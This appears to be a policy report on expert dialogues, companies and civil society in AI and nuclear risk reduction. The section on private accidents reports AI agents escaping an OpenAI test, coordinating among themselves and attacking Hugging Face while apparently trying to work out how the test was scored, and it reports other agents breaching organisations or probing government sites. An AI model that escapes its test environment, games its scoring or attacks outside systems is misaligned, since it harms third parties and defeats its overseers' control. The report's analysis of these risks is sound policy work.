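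Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for the first official American–Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Hass, who took part in the dialogue, calls the Biden administration's attempt at such talks "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Both accounts may be right, since experts can help persuade governments to meet about a subject but can't make them agree on the meeting's purpose.

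Claims like these are hard to check because the talks depend on privacy, which also hides their effects. Participants and their funders have reasons to claim credit, and governments have reasons to present others' ideas as their own. The best evidence would be a dated proposal, a record of the official who received it, and some sign that the government would otherwise have acted differently. For any of the recent dialogues on AI, outsiders have at most the dated proposal.

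An older American–Chinese project shows that a proposal can go unadopted for years. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, published in 2021 by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, warned that a state might mistake spying on its nuclear network for preparation for an attack. American and Chinese experts wrote the paper as a single text, so they could at least agree on how such a mistake might start a war. They considered steps that each government could take alone and steps that the two could take together. Five years later Kahl, Sisson and Jiang were still proposing protections for nuclear command systems. The governments may have considered the idea and rejected it, or it may never have reached anyone with the authority to accept it.

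### Experts from the five

From 2022 to 2024 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran a dialogue among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They held online conferences and four in-person roundtables, and consulted the five governments' disarmament ambassadors, according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024). Political leaders, military officials and AI specialists attended a roundtable in Geneva in December 2024.

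That roundtable discussed a stronger form of human control than the one Biden and Xi had endorsed weeks earlier. Human operators would keep control of all nuclear decisions and assess the AI's output themselves. If a state used software that works with probabilities to detect threats, it would need another source of information for comparison. The software's decisions would also have to be explainable to the operators. State B, the imaginary country whose leader sees only one program's conclusions, would fail the first two requirements and perhaps the third.

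The rule about a second source is the most useful of these because it is concrete. A defence ministry could write it into the instructions for a warning centre, and its own military inspectors could check whether officers followed it. The rule would help less if both sources relied on the same satellites or were affected by the same error in training data, so it would need to require sources that can fail independently.

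Roundtable participants considered transparency ideal but difficult, because it would mean little without verification, which seemed impractical in the short term. Two months later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a policy brief with the Strategic Foresight Group that drew on the dialogue. The brief, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, includes transparency among the principles that governments should accept. It also calls for a ban on offensive AI capabilities, regular audits of AI in NC3, and a high-level meeting of the five at least every two years. Organisers can go further than their participants, so the Russian and Chinese experts may not have supported everything in the brief.

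The consultations gave the organisers a direct route to the five governments. There is no public sign that the governments adopted the framework, and they have not reported discussing AI together since. Still, experts from Russia took part in detailed talks on human control while their government was declining to make its own pledge, a modest result that official meetings have not publicly matched.

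### Scenarios in Stockholm

SIPRI assembled the widest group. On 22–23 September 2025, diplomats and experts, some of them from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, met in Stockholm to work through three scenarios about military AI and nuclear escalation. SIPRI wanted to find out whether AI creates new risks or worsens old ones, a question it had raised in a paper published that June.

If AI merely speeds up a familiar kind of crisis, governments may be able to rely on existing measures such as hotlines and notice of missile tests. They will need other measures if it creates a new kind of crisis, for instance one in which two automated systems react to each other before anyone notices.

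Scenarios also help experts from rival states discuss subjects they cannot easily address directly. An Israeli expert cannot easily discuss how Israel commands weapons whose existence it does not confirm, and a serving Pakistani diplomat will not describe his country's warning centres, but either can say what a commander in an invented crisis might do. However, people may behave differently in an exercise, where a mistake has no real consequences, and what they say about an invented state reveals little about their own.

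SIPRI did not name the seven nuclear-armed states whose experts attended the workshop. Since only two of the nine were absent, at least two of the four outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty must have had experts there, but outsiders cannot tell whether India and Pakistan both did. SIPRI planned to use the results in a publication aimed at specific risk-reduction measures. No effect on any government's policy is publicly known.

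SIPRI has also held a smaller workshop on priorities for AI and nuclear weapons, where participants discussed red lines, transparency and human involvement. The German foreign ministry paid for the workshop and supported the project behind the October 2025 report by Su and colleagues. Ministries are more likely to read research they pay for, so such work may also reach officials this way, although Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own.

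### Workshops in Washington

Some of the most detailed work takes place mainly among Americans. The Institute for Security and Technology followed its April 2025 workshop with a longer project on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), described in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). An executive committee is to guide four working groups on AI competition, global views, technical trends, and norms. The workshop had found that no existing framework credibly covers how to certify or verify military AI, and that policymakers, officers and engineers needed war games designed for AI in NC3.

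The institute lists dialogue across the nuclear-armed states among its aims, but it intends much of the work for American readers, including the Pentagon, US Strategic Command and the National Security Council. The Federation of American Scientists' February 2025 workshop also focused on American concerns. One of its four discussions was about China, and it relied on two academic experts on Chinese policy. Participants asked whether anything China did with AI should change the American analysis. That is a sensible question for Americans to discuss among themselves, but Chinese officials might have wanted to ask whether anything the United States did with AI should change China's analysis.

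Domestic workshops can still achieve things that talks with rivals cannot. The federation's participants noted that the United States had no agreed guidance for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, or for comparing AI with other ways to give leaders more time, such as changing doctrine. The United States could write that guidance without China's agreement. The group included people from the executive branch and Congress, so its ideas could reach policymakers more directly. But an American group can only guess whether another government would accept a joint measure. The project announced in Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) will make that acceptance its main test.

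### The Pugwash precedent

The Cold War equivalent of these dialogues was the Pugwash conferences. They began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's house in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The conferences have continued since, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat.

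The clearest early sign of unofficial dialogue's influence comes from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Negotiators disagreed over how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake without letting many foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed, automatic seismic stations. That December, Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would accept three such stations on Soviet territory. The proposal did not settle the dispute, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, so the stations were no longer necessary.

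The same negotiations showed how informal talk can do harm. Khrushchev also offered two or three inspections a year because he believed Washington would accept that number. His belief was based partly on reports of private conversations with Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who had attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow before he took the job. The Americans denied having made such an offer, and their government asked for more inspections. Khrushchev felt deceived. Officials can talk more easily in private because they can disown what they say, but this also makes their remarks easy to misread.

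Missile defence is the more important case. In 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defences would drive an arms race. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. American scientists had been making that argument to Soviet colleagues since the early 1960s, at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American study group. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Soviet sources and interviews to argue that these contacts helped change minds in Moscow. Emanuel Adler, in a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, also gives a large role to American experts, who developed the theory of arms control and spread it abroad. Sceptics can point out that Moscow had other reasons to sign, since its own defences worked poorly and cost a great deal, and the United States had begun to build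 a rival system.

Evangelista's explanation of when experts succeed matters more for AI than any single case. Few people in the Soviet Union had access to the leaders, but a scientist who did could achieve a lot, because the state carried out what the leaders decided. In a more open system like the American one, experts can get a hearing more easily but have more trouble turning their advice into policy. Present-day China resembles the Soviet case. AI is a formal responsibility of its foreign ministry's arms control department, according to The Straits Times. In Washington, responsibility for AI is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

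The Cold War cases may make track 2 talks look more effective than they are, because historians write more about meetings that seem to have mattered. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a RAND Corporation study of unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia, found that the talks seldom changed policy dramatically. They had more effect on how participants understood security, but those participants often struggled to spread their new views at home.

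Experts discussing AI also lack some of the advantages that helped the physicists. A seismic station gives readings that both sides can examine, as an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences showed in 1986 by installing instruments near a Soviet test site. No comparable instrument can measure how much a rival's officers depend on software. Even the seismic project had limited success, because although the Soviet Union had allowed foreign monitoring on its soil, the United States continued nuclear testing until 1992.

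### Who gets into the room

People who agree to join a dialogue usually believe in its value already. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who contributed to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, has said that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about AI. This may well be true of the experts she has met, but they are not representative of the officers who buy warning software. The circle of participants is also small. Lu Chuanying, for example, co-wrote the 2021 Carnegie paper and contributed to the 2026 Tsinghua collection. Participants who know each other can talk more frankly, but the overlap also means that several reports with similar conclusions may represent fewer independent opinions than they seem to.

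Retired officers and former officials know from experience what a crisis is like and can speak more freely than their successors, but their knowledge goes out of date. A general who left a command centre in 2018 can explain how officers checked a warning then, though he may never have used the software used there now.

Governments often decide who may take part in unofficial dialogues, most obviously in China. At an event covered by China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said a "green light from the top" is essential for progress on AI. Official control makes participants cautious, but it can also make what they say more informative. If the Chinese government lets a retired colonel discuss nuclear command with Americans, it probably does not mind what he intends to say, and it will probably ask him afterwards what he heard.

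Governments can also shut the places where experts meet. In April 2022 Russia closed the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow centre, one of the main places where Russian and Western nuclear experts worked together. Russians took part in the Geneva dialogue on AI, but not in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks or the Carnegie paper. North Korea has no independent experts to send. It has occasionally sent diplomats to meet former American officials, as in Oslo in 2017, so any meeting with North Koreans would in effect be track 1.5. Israeli scholars travel freely, but their government's silence about its nuclear weapons limits what they can usefully say.

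Much of this work would not exist without its funders, who have their own priorities. The Future of Life Institute funded both the Geneva dialogue and the Federation of American Scientists' workshop. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded SIPRI's Stockholm workshop, and Longview Philanthropy, which directs donations towards preventing global catastrophes, funds the Institute for Security and Technology's project. Donors who worry about advanced AI may prefer to fund meetings on AI even when an older problem, such as keeping missiles on high alert, does more to shorten a leader's time to decide. All the known funders of these four projects are also Western, which gives a suspicious government an excuse to stay away.

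### Reaching beyond like-minded states

Four of these dialogues included experts from rival nuclear-armed states. The table shows how many of the 36 possible pairs of nuclear-armed states each brought together, and what seems to have made the meetings possible.

| Dialogue | Nuclear-armed states represented | Pairs | What probably helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua, since 2019 | China and the US | 1 | A host in each country; repeated meetings |
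| Carnegie and Shanghai, 2021 | China and the US | 1 | Joint research by institutes in both countries |
| Geneva dialogue, 2022–2024 | The five | 10 | A Swiss host; consultations with ambassadors |
| Stockholm workshop, 2025 | Seven, unnamed | 21 | Scenarios; SIPRI's earlier work in several regions |

Having a respected local partner seems to matter more than meeting in a neutral country. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, yet experts from seven nuclear-armed states came to Stockholm in 2025. SIPRI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have also co-hosted a closed workshop in Beijing on space and strategic stability, with experts from China and six NATO countries. The Chinese co-host could presumably reassure Chinese participants that their government approved.

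SIPRI's earlier work suggests that dialogues could also begin with regional meetings. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) drew on regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, followed by one in New York for people from several regions. The Sri Lankan workshop dealt with South Asia, and its location meant that Indian and Pakistani experts did not have to travel to each other's country. Participants could work out their regional concerns before explaining them to people from elsewhere. A single global meeting would probably have spent most of its time on China, Russia and the United States.

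The choice of participants can undo these advantages. A Mumbai think tank helped run the Geneva dialogue, but India had no seat because the organisers limited participation to the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This made it easier to consult the five governments through their existing group, but it also repeated the treaty's division between them and other states, although no treaty governed the dialogue.

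Broader dialogues also have the drawback of giving participants less time to understand one another. Experts from seven states met for two days in Stockholm, while the Americans and Chinese have had 14 rounds in which to learn how their counterparts use terms, which subjects they avoid and whom they can reach at home. No publicly known dialogue on AI and nuclear weapons has yet given a group as broad as Stockholm's that much time.

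## What do companies and civil society add?

Companies have records of how AI fails in use, which diplomats and military officers seldom see. Civil society groups can put pressure on governments and involve people whom the nuclear-armed states rarely consult. But the companies known to have joined the discussion are American or American-owned, and several work for the Pentagon or the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Chinese and Russian officials therefore have reason to doubt their neutrality.

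### A nuclear filter and its false alarms

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing whether the AI model Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information. After a year of tests, the agency gave Claude's developer, Anthropic, a list of signs that distinguish questions about building a weapon from questions about reactors, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless, and announced it in August 2025. Like missile-warning software, the classifier searches large amounts of ordinary data for a rare danger, though it has no role in nuclear command.

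In a test on several hundred invented conversations, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent correctly overall. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the conversations were harmless. If there were 400 conversations (Anthropic did not give the exact number), about 110 were harmless. A program that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-nine chance of making no mistakes on 110 of them. Given a million harmless conversations, it would flag about 20,000.

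When Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, it raised false alarms. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. At least some of the errors therefore came during international tension, when real data no longer resembled the test data. Missile-warning software could have the same weakness, with far worse consequences. Developers who have seen this happen can advise defence ministries to ask how a program performed in use as well as in tests.

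The NNSA project also shows how quickly test results go out of date. The agency began by testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic introduced a successor in June, and the agency was testing that model by November, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The American and Chinese leaders took about a year to agree on one sentence about human control. If their governments took as long to negotiate an exchange of test results, the results might describe software that neither side still used.

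According to Anthropic, secrecy was the hardest part of the project. The NNSA could not reveal classified information, and the company had to protect its users' data. They used invented conversations, based on examples from the agency, so that each could check the classifier without seeing the other's secrets. Rival governments could try something similar with invented radar tracks, but they would not have the NNSA's reasons to trust the results their partner reported.

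### Companies in the nuclear weapons laboratories

OpenAI has closer ties to nuclear weapons work. Its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published in January, announced an agreement with the US national laboratories. The company promised to select nuclear security projects carefully and to have researchers with security clearances advise on safety. By August its models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at the Los Alamos laboratory, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). Scientists there planned to use the computer to study how plutonium ages, among other subjects. Such research helps them judge whether old warheads would still work.

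None of this publicly known work concerns missile warning or launch orders. But it gives some OpenAI researchers access to secrets they could not share at an international meeting, and a Chinese participant might wonder whether the researchers would report back to the American government.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed both the extent and the limits of a supplier's influence. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. It then pressed all four to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to operate nuclear or conventional weapons without human involvement.

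The argument reached a crisis over a hypothetical nuclear attack. A defence official said that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two sides gave very different accounts of the conversation. The question was hard for supporters of human control. Firing an interceptor is not nuclear use, so governments' pledges don't cover it, and a person would have little time to approve each step. Yet the sensor data used to intercept the missile would probably also inform the president's decision on whether to retaliate.

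President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. The Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). The dispute was mainly about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it put the future of a nuclear safeguard in doubt. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force. A company can publicly refuse to allow a particular use of its technology, but a government with several suppliers can turn to another one.

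### When a private accident looks like an attack

Companies can also cause the kind of incident that diplomats want to prevent. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

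An intelligence analyst who saw 700 coordinated intruders would probably suspect a foreign government, and few analysts would guess that the intruders were trying to understand a marking scheme.

Other cases came to light that summer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

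The European Leadership Network points out that the OpenAI breach does not show that a language model could get into a nuclear command system. But an agent could cause alarm without getting that far. Suppose an American company's agents probed Chinese government sites during a crisis over Taiwan, and one of them reached a network that also carried radar data. Chinese officers would trace the intrusion to data centres belonging to a Pentagon contractor. If Beijing asked, American officials might sincerely deny any involvement because the company had not yet discovered its mistake. OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to identify its own agents. In a week, China could put its nuclear forces on alert, and the United States could respond in kind.

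China might not believe even a prompt and honest explanation, since any government caught spying could blame a runaway program. To make the explanation credible, the American government would need the company's records, which could show when the test began, what instructions the agents received and whether anyone had chosen a Chinese target. China might still suspect a forgery, so the records would be more convincing if experts from a third country had examined them. There may be no such records if someone has downloaded a model and run it on private computers, as people can with models from several Chinese and American developers.

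### What civil society brings

Survivors of the atomic bombings have described the human cost of nuclear war for decades. In April 2025 Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and two other laureate groups urged Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin to meet and agree on significant nuclear cuts, according to AFP's *Nobel laureates urge Trump, Putin to meet on denuclearisation* (2025). The survivors' average age was then about 86, and soon nobody will be able to give this testimony in person.

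Testimony from people who have seen a city after a nuclear explosion can affect how many false alarms a government will tolerate, though it doesn't help engineers design a warning system. Leaders who weigh the risk of missing an attack against the risk of launching by mistake have to judge how bad each would be, and few of them have met such a witness.

Campaigners and independent scientists have also uncovered facts that governments played down. From 1958, volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth, in which scientists found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests. The findings added to public pressure for the 1963 test ban. AI in a warning centre leaves no such physical trace, so outsiders depend on whistleblowers, companies and legislatures. The physicist Laura Grego told Truthout that Congress still has strong influence because it controls funding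 for American nuclear weapons. Its members could ask what AI a new warning system contains before funding it.

Alexandra Bell, the former State Department official who now heads the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told Truthout that every major reduction in nuclear threats had followed years or decades of grassroots work. She is right about the pattern, but arsenals also grew for long periods while campaigns continued. Campaigns work best in countries where people can protest and legislators can refuse funding. The governments of China, Russia and North Korea face much less pressure at home, so American, British or French officials may complain that campaigners ask only one side to disclose anything.

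Non-governmental groups can also organise meetings across regions. During a session of the UN disarmament committee, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held a dinner for diplomats from all five nuclear-weapon-free zones: Africa, Central Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, South-East Asia and the South Pacific. States in these zones have given up nuclear weapons by treaty and do not take part in P5 meetings. The dinner was about strengthening the zones, not about AI, but it shows that a non-profit can bring together governments from most of the southern hemisphere without first negotiating who may attend.

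### The Rome assembly

The broadest of these gatherings so far was the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, which brought together more than 200 people on 14–16 July 2026. They included 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). The Vatican hosted the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, and participants presented their declaration at Rome's city hall on the third. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which American and Soviet doctors founded in 1980, was one of the two groups that initiated the meeting.

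Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that nuclear scholars and religious leaders met AI experts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at an assembly. The Indian nuclear scholar Manpreet Sethi and the Chinese scholar Tong Zhao took part, according to APLN (2026). The assembly therefore included an Indian expert, unlike the earlier Geneva dialogue among experts from the five nuclear-weapon states.

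Participants adopted six principles, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) and usually called the Rome Declaration. The table compares their main demands on AI and nuclear risk with what governments had already said.

| Demand | Who would have to act | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| No automated system makes the final decision to launch | Nuclear-armed states | Little for the six states that already accept human decision-making |
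| A treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems | Governments | A legal duty, though the declaration does not define "reckless" |
| Fail-safe reviews of how AI could manipulate nuclear forces or take control of them | Nuclear-armed states | A practical check that each state could make alone |
| Lower alert levels, more decision time and a move away from launch on warning | Nuclear-armed states | More time to discover a false alarm, whatever software caused it |
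| Published principles for AI models, and liability if the models break them | Developers | Duties for companies, which governments' nuclear pledges leave out |
| No fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and halt it | Developers and governments | A limit on AI research itself |

The treaty proposal has a serious weakness, since no government would describe its own use of AI as reckless. The participants wanted the treaty to maintain "meaningful human control", a phrase that China had rejected in 2025 as undefined. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), discussion kept returning to how to understand and define the phrase. The demands on alert levels and decision time are clearer and would do more to prevent a mistaken launch, but they would require the nuclear-armed states to change their military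 plans.

The size of the Rome meeting may have made it harder to produce precise proposals. An earlier assembly in Chicago in July 2025 included about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts, according to *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). The European Leadership Network considers the Chicago proposals on human control and decision time more specific than those from Rome, where participants also addressed job losses, disinformation and the education of young people.

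No nuclear-armed government is publicly known to have acted on the declaration. The closest official statement came in December, when the parties to the nuclear ban treaty called for human control and warned about AI in early warning. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons attended the Rome assembly and spoke in support of the December conference. But many of the treaty's parties had already supported a similar demand at the UN in 2025, so they probably didn't need persuading.

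The Vatican has access to diplomatic forums that other campaigners lack, because the Holy See takes part in diplomacy as a state does. At the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, its representative called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026). It could also raise the Rome demands there, in front of all nine nuclear-armed states, though the Conference's deadlock would make negotiation unlikely.

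### Should they be in the room?

Secrecy limits what outsiders can contribute. A developer cannot say how a model would perform in a warning centre without knowing what data it would receive, and Su and colleagues stress that the structure of nuclear command systems is opaque and varies greatly between states. Companies also have secrets. However, much of what officials need from them is general, such as how a program behaves when real data differ from its training data, and a company can explain that without access to a warning system.

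Concerns about commercial interest are harder to dismiss. A company may exaggerate its product's reliability to win a contract, or exaggerate the dangers of AI to bring in rules that hurt its competitors. Anthropic produced the figures for its classifier itself, although the NNSA checked test results during development. Officials already hear such claims from suppliers, usually in private sales meetings. In a wider discussion, independent researchers and rival companies can challenge the claims.

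The companies' ties to one government are a greater obstacle to a forum that includes rival states. Anthropic offered its classifier method to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four American companies founded, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A Chinese company could hardly do the same, because the NNSA maintains American nuclear warheads.

Published accounts of the Rome assembly name no Chinese or Russian companies, and it is unclear whether the organisers invited any. Their absence matters because the participants asked for a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI, which American companies will resist if they expect Chinese ones to continue. Chinese academics can explain their government's concerns, but they may not know how a Chinese developer tests its models or whether the developer would notice if an agent escaped. Chinese companies also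 have ties to their government, so inviting them would not make the discussion independent of governments, but it would let engineers from each side question one another.

The ban on chemical weapons is an encouraging precedent. In 1989 officials from more than 60 countries met chemical companies in Canberra, and industry later helped negotiators design inspections that protected trade secrets. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states later joined the treaty; Israel signed but did not ratify it, and North Korea stayed out. The comparison is imperfect, because inspectors can visit a chemical plant and take samples, whereas AI developers could not open a foreign warning centre to anyone. Chemical companies also wanted to avoid the trade restrictions the treaty places on countries outside it. AI companies have no comparable reason to support limits on nuclear uses of AI.

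Critics also argue that wide participation drives officials away. An officer will not discuss the weaknesses of a warning system in front of journalists, competitors and people who want to abolish the weapons it serves. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the ban treaty's conference, but they had reason enough to stay away whoever else attended, because the treaty would require them to disarm. Britain, France and Pakistan co-sponsored the UN resolution that set up the June 2026 meeting on military AI, where companies and civil society took part alongside governments. Those three governments, at least, were willing to discuss AI with outsiders present when the agenda did not threaten their arsenals, though they would still want to discuss their warning centres in private.

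## How could a more inclusive forum be built, and what would it work on?

In October 2025 Su and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, judged that creating a dedicated forum on AI and nuclear weapons was "not realistic". The nine nuclear-armed states distrust one another, and their progress with military AI differs so much that they lack a common technical starting point. Existing forums either leave out some of the nine or have too narrow a mandate. Su and colleagues still recommend using two of them as "incubators for ideas": the REAIM summits on military AI and the working groups of CEND, an American initiative that eight of the nine have joined. The five nuclear-weapon states could take up the results later, and eventually a UN body might.

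In November 2026, Perry World House argued more hopefully that stalled nuclear diplomacy might "piggyback" on the momentum of efforts to manage AI's risks. It considered fast technical change and the role of private companies real obstacles, but "frequently overstated". Armed forces absorb new software slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date within months. Governments could also refer to companies' testing methods in an agreement without revealing a secret programme, because those methods are partly public.

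These views can be reconciled, because Su and colleagues doubt that governments would create a new institution, while Perry World House recommends a subject for discussion. Fiona Cunningham and Michael Horowitz lead its project, which has a $385,000 grant, and Cunningham has stressed US–China cooperation. A forum of all nine nuclear-armed states would be a much larger undertaking.

The argument that new technology is absorbed slowly is convincing for satellites and launch links, which take years to replace. It is weaker for the intelligence offices around them, where an analyst could start using a new language model soon after its release. An agreement on who must check a machine's report would therefore last longer than one on a particular kind of software.

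Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stressing that AI can greatly increase a state's power. That gives governments a reason to resist limits on AI, but it is a weaker objection to a procedure for reporting accidents, which would leave each side's technology unchanged.

### Five possible designs

| Design | Members | Decisions | Secrecy | Likely output |
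|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks among the five, widened to India and Pakistan | Officials from seven states | Consensus | High | Private understandings, perhaps a joint statement |
| A CEND or REAIM working group | Any willing government | CEND takes no votes; REAIM states choose whether to endorse a text | CEND hides speakers' names; REAIM publishes its texts | A list of measures or voluntary principles |
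| A UN expert group or open-ended group | Usually 15 to 25 states, or all 193 | Usually consensus | Expert groups meet in private, open-ended groups mostly in public | A report to the General Assembly |
| Linked regional dialogues | Rivals and neighbours in each region | Each region decides for itself | Varies | Regional procedures that use the same terms |
| A standing track 1.5 body | Experts, and officials in a private capacity | Participants draft and governments choose | High, with published summaries | Draft texts and exercises |

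Adding India and Pakistan to the five would raise the number of pairs of nuclear-armed states in the forum from 10 to 21. The new pairs would include China–India and India–Pakistan, whose soldiers have killed one another in border clashes since 2020. But the five meet as nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and other parties to the treaty could complain that India and Pakistan were gaining one of its privileges without joining it. China has used a similar argument to keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports.

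The five also find it hard to negotiate among themselves. In February 2026 American officials met a Russian delegation in Geneva and planned to meet a Chinese one the next day to discuss a possible multilateral treaty. China's disarmament ambassador had already said China would not join new arms control negotiations (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US meeting Russian and Chinese delegations for nuclear arms control talks*). A more modest step would be to invite India and Pakistan as guests for one agenda item. The European Leadership Network has suggested topics for the five that would suit such a session, including incident communication and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems.

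An AI group could copy CEND's format. At CEND's first meeting, in 2019, the organisers randomly divided about 100 representatives into three groups, which rotated through three topics. An expert in each group then summarised the points of agreement (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Hosts Nuclear Disarmament Working Group*). Random groups make it harder for allies to sit together and repeat an agreed position. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it (opening remarks, New Paradigms Forum, *Inaugurating a New and More Realistic Global Disarmament Dialogue*).

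The CEND talks were generally for governments only, with separate events for civil society, according to *From "Planning" to "Doing"*, a speech by the American official in charge (Ford, 2020). But the Arms Control Association's *CEND Working Groups Discuss Disarmament* reports that outside experts served as facilitators. AI engineers could take part in the same way. One facilitator was Wilfred Wan, who co-wrote the SIPRI report that recommends CEND, so he knows the format well but is not a disinterested judge of it.

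The German Federal Foreign Office's *Package of Risk Reduction Measures by CEND* (June 2024) presented a list of measures from the CEND subgroup on risk reduction. The co-chairs wrote the conclusions on their own responsibility and stated that these did not reflect a consensus. This let them finish the text without any government having to defend it, but it also means that no government is obliged to carry out the measures. REAIM texts carry somewhat more weight because states endorse them by name, though neither China nor the United States endorsed the latest one.

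The General Assembly could set up a UN group by majority vote, even if the nuclear-armed states objected, but it could not make them contribute. The group could copy the mandate of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which for 2024–26 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to SIPRI. This allowed governments to work on the content before deciding whether it should be legally binding. Su and colleagues propose starting smaller, with a UN study to find out which risks states consider most urgent. Since six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, a study may be the most the UN could achieve for now.

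Regional dialogues could deal with the crises their members fear. Indians and Pakistanis could discuss missiles that arrive within minutes, while Europeans could work through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Britain, France, Russia and the United States. The European Leadership Network thinks the OSCE could examine AI-enabled conventional exercises but should not ask states to disclose their nuclear systems. If the regions used the same terms and the same form for reporting incidents, officials in Beijing could understand a notice written for Islamabad. A Middle Eastern dialogue would be the hardest to start, because Israel's neighbours would probably want to discuss its nuclear arsenal before discussing its AI.

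The main advantage of a standing track 1.5 body is continuity. The Pugwash conferences had been meeting for 11 years by the time of the NPT in 1968, and Hallberg, Al-Shahristani and Neuneck (2026) credit their "quiet and patient science diplomacy" with helping to create the conditions for the treaty. All three sit on the Pugwash Council, so this is the organisation's own account. The programme of the 2025 Pugwash conference in Hiroshima combined open lectures with closed sessions and parallel working groups (Pugwash, 2025). A body on AI could similarly hold public lectures on how software fails and do its drafting in private. But it would have no authority over governments, and it would need donors whom rival states could all tolerate.

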